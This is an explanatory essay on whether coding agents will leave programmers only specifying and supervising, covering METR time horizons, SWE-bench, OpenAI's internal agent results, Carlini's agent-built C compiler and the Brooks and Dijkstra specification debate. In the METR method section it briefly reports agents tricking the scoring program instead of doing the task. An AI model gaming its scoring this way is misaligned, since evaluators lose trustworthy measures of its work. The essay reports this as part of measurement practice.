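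Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. The company later gave a more cautious figure for merged code, which doesn't clearly reach 90% even fourteen months after the forecast. Still, the share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The blog Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in *Claim Chowder* (2026) called it "too facile" instead.

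Amodei now attaches less importance to the number. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described several stages in between, in which AI would first write all the lines, then do 90% of engineers' tasks, including setting up systems and testing features, and then do all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers might find new work at a higher level.

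Patel pointed out that compilers already write all the lines of code, which is close to what Parnas said in 1985. By the standards of someone who wrote instruction codes by hand, computers have produced nearly all code for decades, so AI's share of code, even at 100%, doesn't measure how much work is left for people. Amodei's next forecast, at Davos in January 2026, was about tasks rather than lines of code. He said AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering.

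### The skeptics' forecast

In 2023, Mohammadi and colleagues built on Yellin's reply to Welsh and predicted that AI would be limited to writing small programs and making routine adaptations. They argued that someone has to specify a program whether a human or an AI writes it, and that in practice this is feasible only if the program is small or belongs to a product line, so that most of its requirements are already settled. They gave no deadline, and said the limit might disappear if prompts became as expressive as the methods engineers use to describe requirements.

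By early 2026, AI had written large programs that weren't variants of an existing product line, contradicting the forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) lists a web browser, a C compiler and the conversion of a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

The reasoning behind the forecast held up better than the forecast. Cotra describes all three tasks as extremely well specified. The C language has a published standard, and the original game shows what the converted one should do. Mohammadi and colleagues had overlooked large programs that already have a written specification, or for which an existing program can serve as one.

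Agents also do a lot of work inside existing systems. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. This goal, too, was easy to state and measure. Building a large new product whose users disagree about what they want would better test the skeptics' argument.

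### Forecasts of full automation

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, originally gave 2027 as the year of "fully autonomous coding", according to The Gentle Light. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* defines the milestone, a "superhuman coder", as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

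The forecasters moved their estimates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In a later update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the original scenario.

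None of these dates has arrived, and the definition has changed. The 2026 forecasts are about an "Automated Coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could have this preference and still find its engineers worth their salaries, so the milestone could arrive before the occupation disappears, even at that company.

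Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, made a forecast that is easier to check, about the *time horizon* of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In January 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra predicted 24 because recent progress looked faster. Her 20th and 80th percentile estimates were 15 and 40 hours.

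Cotra gave up this forecast on March 5, seven weeks after making it. METR had estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The estimate was half the predicted 24 hours and very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours.

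It may be impossible to say exactly how far off the January forecast was, because METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

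## What coding agents can and cannot do

The first premise of the supervisory-role argument is that AI will be able to write nearly all code. One way to test this is to give an agent a task that a programmer would otherwise do and see whether it succeeds. This is a better test than measuring AI's share of the code written today, because people may be keeping the hardest parts for themselves. Some researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score. Since 2026, there have also been records of how agents do on tasks people give them at work, and those results are much worse than the benchmark results.

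### Real bugs and hidden tests

SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in October 2023, was the best-known coding benchmark for about two years. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. To make each task, the researchers took a pull request that had fixed a reported problem and restored the code to its state just before the fix. The AI gets the old code and the bug report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It doesn't see the tests that go with the developers' own fix.

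If the online shop's software were one of these projects, the reported bug might be that customers who cancel an order twice get two refunds. One hidden test would cancel an order twice and check for a single refund, and the old code would fail it. Other tests would check things that already worked, such as returning the items to stock. The AI solves the task only if all of these tests pass, so a change that fixed the refunds but stopped returning items to stock would fail.

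When SWE-bench launched, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of its tasks. The model had no agent loop and wrote each change in a single attempt, using files selected by a search. By the spring of 2024, agents that could open files and run code solved roughly one task in eight. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Most later scores refer to this version.

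Scores on the benchmark rose quickly, though more slowly than some people expected. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* announced a new record in April 2025. In tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter put the best score at about 64% when the *AI 2027* scenario came out that April and 75% in August. The scenario had predicted 85% by August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November.

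By then scores on the benchmark were close to their ceiling. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The company had examined tasks its models kept failing and found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require the exact words "This order can no longer be cancelled", which the bug report never mentioned. Models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, because the projects are public and were in their training data.

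The tasks were also small. The developers who screened them estimated that about nine in ten would take an experienced programmer less than an hour. So a high score shows that an agent can fix a described bug in an existing program, but not that it can complete a task that takes a week.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon deals with this by putting short and long tasks on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give more of the statistical detail. It works like this:

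1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks. The shortest involve looking up a fact, and the longest take a person up to about 30 hours.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's figure instead.
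3. An agent attempts each task six times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve in step 4 is a *logistic curve*. It uses the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If t is the human time in minutes, the formula is

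ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

METR fits α and β separately to each agent's successes and failures. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from four hours to eight.

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo. These two points determine the whole curve. At 137 minutes the odds of success are 1 to 1, so the left side of the formula is 0. At 25 minutes the odds are 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes about 2.45 doublings, so β is about 1.39/2.45, or 0.56, and α is about 4.0. Each time a task doubles in length,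 the odds of success fall to about 57% of what they were.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve reaches 99% reliability only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. This is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks. But anyone who wants to leave an agent completely unsupervised needs that level of reliability, and a 50% time horizon is weak evidence of it.

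The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Tasks of similar length can also differ greatly in how reliably an agent completes them. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas the standard curve predicts about 60%. So something besides length makes a task hard for an AI, and running a failed task again often won't help.

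### The November 2026 update

In 2026, the method began to run out of tasks that were long enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) had already added longer tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. By May, the best model had reached the limit of the longer tasks too.

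On November 20, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

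| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the differences between them are much larger than the changes from the January revision.

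Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, reported the same pace and put growth before 2024 at only about threefold a year. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer increase the amount so quickly, but growth had not slowed as of November.

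### How far to trust the estimates

The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons changed much more. People differ a lot in how fast they work, and if METR's experts were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by that much, every time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

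The two results are compatible because an error that makes every task look twice as long also makes every time horizon twice as long. This moves the line on the chart up without changing its slope. An error that affected only long tasks would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

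Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the shape of the curve instead. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, they replaced the straight line in the formula with one that could bend, and used METR's data on 228 tasks to determine where. They tested both versions by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had made predictions for every family. The line that could bend made better predictions on all 12 of their measures.

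For an AI, difficulty turned out to be nearly flat across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, since models passed through the flat stretch on their way up from GPT-4's 4 minutes. It doesn't affect progress since mid-2025, when the best models were already well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows the shape of the line beyond the longest tasks in their data, which take about 30 hours. The jump to a working week would mean less than it seems to if the line is flat there, and more if it is steep.

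### What the tasks leave out

METR itself warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can do a programmer's full day of work. One reason is that the people whose times it used as the human baseline had never seen the tasks before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who has maintained the shop's software for years knows where it handles refunds and why gift cards are awkward, and might do in half an hour what takes a newcomer two hours. An agent with a two-hour time horizon can therefore replace much less than two hours of that person's work.

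METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most jobs, because METR writes the instructions to include everything needed. The shop's request for a cancel button would not qualify, because a programmer would first have to ask what the warehouse and the customers wanted. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even among tasks that were scored automatically.

Automatic scoring also misses some flaws, since code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or badly suited to the rest of the system. METR says that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result. The November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that agents remained weaker at these than at coding. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the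 research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

The time horizon is still some evidence about premise 1, because much of programming consists of well-described tasks with a clear test of success, especially once somebody has written the specification. But it measures how well agents perform after the task and its test have been defined, and programmers often have to define them themselves.

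### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's research staff give coding agents tasks with the difficulties of real work, such as unclear instructions and a huge existing code base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents working without human help completed 46% of these tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

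Success varied a great deal with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which means watching a long computation and noticing when something has gone wrong. They failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Monitoring is useful, but it isn't writing code, so the 79% figure has little bearing on premise 1. The 25% success rate on inference code is more relevant, although inference code has to be fast as well as correct, which makes it unusually demanding compared with work such as adding a cancel button to a company's website.

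OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, describes how the company produces such figures. An AI classifier reads the records of agents' work, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier can't determine. These may well include many of the vaguer tasks, and if agents do badly on those, the published success rates are too high.

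The earlier report also shows that in the first half of 2026 and the weeks around it, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is supervision in Welsh's sense, but it happens during the work as well as when the result comes back.

Even so, the staff found agents worth using. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. Agents were especially good at troubleshooting OpenAI's internal research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what agents produced. That could be because agents are bad at it or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

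The choice of tasks also affects the trend. OpenAI's researchers gave agents more difficult work as the year went on. If people give better agents harder problems, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because two tasks of the same length can differ in how clear they are.

### Why the two measures disagree

In METR's tests, the best agents succeed half the time on tasks that take people about a week, while in OpenAI's they succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks that take two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures like OpenAI's are the ones to believe and that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do.

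Naam compares 80% time horizons. METR hadn't measured all the models, so Naam estimated their time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For the best models on September 1, 2026, this gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times a similar one from Google. Those ratios imply internal time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam used the same models for both figures instead of the best available, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

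Some of the gap comes from the choice of 80%. Naam discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find the bug behind a disappointing result when there is no bug. If one request in five were like this, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%, however short the tasks were. Few of METR's tasks are impossible, since most have been completed by at least one person. The OpenAI figures fit this explanation fairly well. At OpenAI, agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, yet they fall below 80% on tasks longer than about 12 minutes. GPT-5's success on METR's tasks fell much more quickly with length, which suggests that many failures at OpenAI have little to do with task length.

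Impossible requests probably don't explain the whole difference between the charts. Agents at OpenAI also have to cope with missing context and vague goals, which METR's tasks avoid on purpose. Whether programmers can stop writing code depends more on what causes this difference than on which chart is right. If agents fail mainly because they aren't told enough, better instructions will fix much of the problem, and people who can write them will be in demand. But if agents can't handle a large, unusual system even with good instructions, programmers will still have to write some of the code.

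### A compiler for $20,000

The C compiler, one of the three large programs on Cotra's list, is an example of what agents can do with good instructions. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described the project in February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on the same code base for about two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code in Rust, without internet access. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most standard test suites for C compilers.

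Carlini wrote none of the compiler but did a lot of other work, mostly on the tests. The agents tried to pass whatever tests they were given, so a faulty test could lead them to solve the wrong problem. Carlini also shortened the tests' output so that it wouldn't fill up the limited text a model can take in, and added checks that stopped new changes from breaking old features. A simple program restarted each agent with a new task whenever it finished one.

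The agents got stuck when they reached Linux. Earlier they could divide up hundreds of separate failing tests, but compiling Linux is one enormous task, so all sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, to compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the result failed, the new compiler must have mishandled some of its files, so different agents could look for different bugs in different sets of files. Carlini, rather than the agents, came up with this idea, which required knowing how compilers and large builds work.

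The compiler also had weaknesses. It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the final steps of producing a program were still unreliable. Even with all optimizations switched off, GCC produced faster programs. Toward the end, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

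Few software projects start with as much help as the compiler project had. It had a published standard for C, large test collections, and an existing compiler that could be used to check almost any detail of how the new one should behave. The shop has none of these for its cancellation policy. Still, the compiler shows that size alone no longer keeps agents from finishing a program. If people can break the work into pieces and check each piece automatically, agents can write far more code than their time horizons would suggest.

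### Which tasks agents finish

Agents do best on tasks where a computer can check the result, because developers train models with the same kind of automatic check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without easy checks. So the progress on coding benchmarks is real, but probably faster than progress on the rest of a programmer's work.

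By late 2026, agents could usually fix a well-described bug, write a feature from a clear specification, convert a program to a new platform and find faults in a system with informative error messages. They failed more often when the request was vague, when the necessary knowledge wasn't written down, or when the code had to run very fast inside a complicated system. The length of a task also mattered, but less than it had a year earlier, because people could divide a long task that had good tests.

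Premise 1 is therefore close to true for well-specified code, but not yet for code in general. Even at OpenAI, where the staff have some of the best models and know them well, agents working alone failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks people gave them.

That could change soon. The odds of an agent succeeding on those tasks nearly tripled between March and October 2026, from about 0.3 to 0.85. If they tripled again over the next seven months, agents would complete around 70% of such tasks by May 2027. But two data points are a poor basis for a forecast. And if many of the remaining failures come from unclear or impossible requests, better models alone won't remove them.

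## The argument that someone must still specify the program

The critics' main argument against Welsh also rests on unclear requests. Even an agent that never made a coding mistake would need instructions on what to build, and the critics think that working these out in enough detail is already programming. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) opens with a comic in which two people discuss replacing coders with written specifications, and one jokes that a specification precise enough for that is already called code.

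Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A program settles many cases that a request leaves open.
2. Someone has to settle them.
3. A statement that settles them all is as exact as a program.
4. So whoever writes that statement is programming, whatever language they write it in.

### Two ways to remove duplicates

Suppose an employee of the online shop asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers from the list". It sounds like a complete instruction, but it leaves at least six questions open:

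1. Are two entries the same customer if they share an email address, a name, a street address, or some combination of these?
2. Do capital letters, accents and stray spaces make a difference?
3. Do two blank email addresses count as the same address?
4. Should the older entry stay, or the newer one, or should the program combine them?
5. What happens to the orders and refunds that belong to a deleted entry?
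6. If a customer has unsubscribed from advertising under one entry but not the other, may the shop still send it?

The list has five entries, with the oldest first:

| Entry | Name | Email | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Costa | ana@mail | Mill Lane |
| 2 | Ana Costa | ana@mail | Hill Road |
| 3 | Ben Osei | osei@mail | Park Street |
| 4 | Carla Osei | osei@mail | Park Street |
| 5 | Ana Costa | costa@post | North Road |

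Entries 1 and 2 are the same person, before and after moving house. Ben and Carla Osei are a couple who share an email address. Entry 5 is a different Ana Costa.

An agent could write a program that compares email addresses and keeps the oldest entry for each:

```
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    kept = {}
    for c in customers:
        if c.email not in kept:
            kept[c.email] = c
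    return list(kept.values())
```

It could just as well write one that compares names and keeps the newest entry:

```
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    kept = {}
    for c in customers:
        kept[c.name] = c
    return list(kept.values())
```

The first program returns entries 1, 3 and 5. It has deleted Carla Osei and kept an old address for the first Ana Costa. The second returns entries 3, 4 and 5, so the first Ana Costa is missing. Both programs satisfy the request on some reading of "duplicate", but someone who knew these people would have kept four customers. Both programs return three, so a test that only counted the results would give the same result for both.

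Both programs settle all of the first four questions. The first program, for example, treats all blank email addresses as the same address, so it would keep only one of the customers who gave no address. The code has no explicit rule for blanks, and whoever wrote it may never have thought about them. But the computer has to do something with a blank address, so step 1 of the argument is hard to deny.

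### Dijkstra's note and Yellin's essay

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was an early critic of programming in ordinary language. Some people hoped that machines would become easier to use if they accepted instructions in English or Dutch. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) replied that dividing a job between a person and a machine adds the work of communicating between them, and that a badly chosen interface can leave both with more to do.

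He also appealed to the history of mathematics, arguing that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that progress came from the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Formal symbols have only a few simple rules, and following them rules out a lot of nonsense. Native languages feel natural, he wrote, because they make it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in ordinary language, computer science would consist mainly of trying to develop a formal one.

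People often cite Dijkstra's note in support of the four-step argument, but it is mostly about nonsensical statements, and the request to remove duplicates is incomplete rather than nonsensical. Both programs were in Python, and both still deleted a real customer. Dijkstra's point about communication fits the example better. The employee avoids writing five lines of code but has to explain what counts as a duplicate and then check which customers the program deleted.

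*The Premature Obituary of Programming* (Yellin, 2023), published a month after Welsh's essay, makes the argument from undecided cases more clearly. Yellin, a vice president at IBM Cloud, wrote that the case for AI replacing programmers assumes that describing a program in ordinary language is much easier than writing the code. The AI systems of 2022 could solve programming competition problems, which are hard but fairly simple to specify. Many real systems are orders of magnitude more complex to specify, and people can discover some of the requirements only by trial and error.

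Yellin had several other objections, and most of them have aged less well:

| Objection in 2023 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can't write programs for new hardware, new frameworks or new problems, because its training code has no examples of them. | Largely overtaken, since agents can read documentation and try things out. |
| Only the largest organizations can afford the computing power. | Overtaken. Most professional developers now use agents. |
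| AI needs sample inputs and outputs to weed out bad programs, and many programs have no simple ones. | Partly overtaken. Agents write their own tests, but may build the same misunderstanding into them. |
| A program has to be exactly right, and one misplaced character can ruin it. | Still true of programs, but agents now run their code and repair most such slips. |
| Designs change as the members of a team exchange ideas. | Still true of large projects. |
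| As AI-written code fills public collections, models will have less variety to learn from. | Not visible so far. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable results. |
| A company's own systems offer too little code to learn from. | Partly overtaken, judging by agents' work on OpenAI's own code. |
| Fields where mistakes are very costly won't use AI to write code. | A forecast about caution, which better models alone can't refute. |

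The objections that fared worst were about what a model could learn from existing code. The specification objection doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because even a better programmer, human or not, can't tell from the words alone whether the shop counts the Oseis as one customer or two.

### Brooks's essence and accidents

The critics' claim that specifying is the harder part of programming goes back to Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divided the difficulties of software into two kinds, using terms from Aristotle. *Essential* difficulties belong to the software itself, which Brooks described as a structure of interlocking concepts that someone has to specify, design and test. *Accidental* difficulties come from how the software is produced, such as expressing the structure in a programming language and fitting it into a computer's memory. For example, deciding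 whether a couple who share an email address count as one customer or two is an essential difficulty, while remembering where Python needs a colon is an accidental one.

Brooks thought the essence of programming would stay hard for four reasons. Software is complex because programmers merge similar parts, leaving no two alike. It has to conform to arbitrary rules that different people made up at different times. People keep wanting to change it, and it has no physical shape that anyone could draw the way a floor plan shows a building.

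From this he derived a limit on any new tool. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of a project's time and a tool eliminates that work, the project goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. If *a* is one half, the project goes twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine tenths, and Brooks believed that earlier inventions, above all high-level languages, had already pushed it well below that. The remaining difficulty was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

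The limit applies fully to a tool that only writes down what a programmer has already designed. If a developer spends 30% of the week writing code, perfect autocomplete makes the week's work at most 1.43 times as fast. But Brooks counted design and testing as essential, and coding agents now do some of both. The maximum gain therefore depends on how much work people still do, essential or accidental. Brooks doubted that the AI of his day, mainly systems of rules collected from human experts, would address the essential work. He did not show that only people could do it, and his forecast covered only the following decade.

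Brooks also wrote that clients don't know what they want and usually don't know which questions they have to answer. He thought it impossible for a client, even with an engineer's help, to specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. This is a problem for the critics because, if he was right, human programmers have never worked from a specification that covers every case, and an agent doesn't need one to match them.

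### How exact a request has to be

Many of the gaps in a request don't matter. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, sort them by what the person who makes the request has in mind:

- **A clear intention.** The shop's employee wants to keep every customer's order history and assumes that this goes without saying.
- **Delegation.** The employee has no view on how to protect the list if the computer crashes halfway, but expects the agent to choose well.
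- **A latent preference.** The employee hasn't thought about addresses, but on seeing the result will want the newer one.
- **Indifference.** The employee doesn't care whether the program calls its table `kept` or something else.

A wrong guess does harm in the first three cases but not in the last. In step 3 of their argument, the critics treat all open cases alike, so they demand more exactness than the employee needs.

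Wagner and colleagues still defend a version of the critics' conclusion with information theory, which measures a message in *bits*, the number of yes-or-no choices it conveys. Let H be the average number of bits it takes to single out one exact program among all those a person might want. Code always costs H + R bits, where R is the redundancy of the programming language, because code settles everything whether or not anyone cares. A request in English only has to convey the s bits that the person does care about, but it costs at least Δ bits more than that, since English developed for talking about everything and isn't tuned to programs. English can therefore be shorter only if s + Δ < H + R. The break-even point is

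s* = H + R − Δ

If, for illustration, H is 1,000 bits, R is 100 and Δ is 300, the code takes 1,100 bits and the break-even point is 800. A loose request that fixes 50 bits could take as few as 350 bits in English, but one that fixes 900 would take at least 1,200, which is longer than the code.

The derivation is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title, that natural language should not fully replace formal languages. If the programming language is the wordier of the two, with R at 400, the break-even point rises to 1,100 bits. A request can specify at most H, which is 1,000, so English could always be shorter. Wagner and colleagues expect programming languages to be more efficient in their own field but don't measure whether they are. They also count length rather than effort, and concede that learning a formal language takes effort. Most importantly,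 hardly anyone wants one exact program. A person with a particular picture in mind may care about every part of it, but the shop would be happy with any of the many programs that kept the right four customers.

Sorting is the standard example of a task whose specification is much shorter than its program. A program that sorts a list of numbers must return exactly the same numbers, with none placed before a smaller one. That specification is complete without mentioning a method, so Quicksort and many other procedures satisfy it. Brooks acknowledged this exception, noting that programs for generating sorting code worked well because a few parameters describe the problem and experts know many methods and when to use each. He found it hard even to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software.

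*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* describes database queries as specifications that are easy to read and leave the database free to choose how to run them. Programmers add detail only when a query runs too slowly. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications, and a language model produces code that a proof checker must accept. For instance, once someone has specified how to turn a number into text, specifying the reverse takes almost no further work, because the number for a given text is the one that would produce it.

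*Djinnlang* also addresses the objection that specifications will contain as many errors as programs do. It concedes that some errors will remain, but reverses the old programming rule "don't repeat yourself". It proposes that people describe what they want in as many ways as they can, so that the checker can find contradictions between the descriptions.

Short specifications still have to be exact. If the definition of sorting left out "exactly the same numbers", a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. So the sorting example refutes the comic's joke that a precise specification is code, but it doesn't show that vague instructions are enough.

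### Defaults, questions and prototypes

Conffab's post, by a software engineer with decades of experience, argues that vague instructions are often good enough, because "reasonably imprecise descriptions" can now produce something very close to the intended system. The engineer largely agreed with the comic until late 2025, having watched repeated attempts to get rid of programmers fail because the software only did what someone had meticulously specified. The post gives no measurements, but an obvious explanation is that a model has learned from many customer lists and can fill the gaps with the usual choices, such as ignoring capital letters in email addresses.

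People also accept other people's choices when doing so saves enough money. Brooks recalled that companies in the 1950s and 1960s refused to buy ready-made payroll programs because their own requirements were too special. By the 1980s they were buying them in large numbers, although the programs hadn't changed much. A company that had paid $2 million for a computer could afford $250,000 for custom software, but one that had paid $50,000 couldn't, so it adapted its payroll procedures to a ready-made program. Many of the requirements had been only preferences. AI may have the opposite effect, because people have less reason to accept a standard program if a custom one costs almost nothing.

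An agent can also ask what counts as a duplicate before deleting any entries, as a human programmer probably would. The employee can then answer in a sentence, without having thought of the question or knowing any Python. In an article on vibe coding, Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist known for work on formal specification, calls prompt engineering a form of requirements engineering, "one of the toughest disciplines of software engineering" (Meyer, 2025). If the agent asks the right questions, it takes over part of that discipline.

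A third option is to show the employee a *prototype*, a rough version to try out. Brooks recommended prototypes as a way to find out what clients want, and they have become much cheaper to build. Before deleting anything, the agent could display the entries it planned to remove. The employee would see Carla Osei among them and notice the problem with shared email addresses at once. This works for latent preferences, which people can't put into a request because they don't know they have them. It works less well for rare cases, because the employee won't notice what happens to blank addresses if none are displayed.

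### Experiments with incomplete instructions

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps AI models to ask questions. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer summary of the bug report for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Six models then worked on the tasks under three conditions, with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a requirement to question a simulated user. The simulated user was a second AI that had the full report and knew which files needed changes, and it answered only from that information.

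Every model did worse with the summary alone than with the full report. Being able to ask questions significantly improved every model's results over the summary alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 made the best use of the answers, solving 89% as many tasks as it did with the full report, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1. But the models almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. Even when encouraged to ask, most were poor at identifying which reports lacked information, though Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time.

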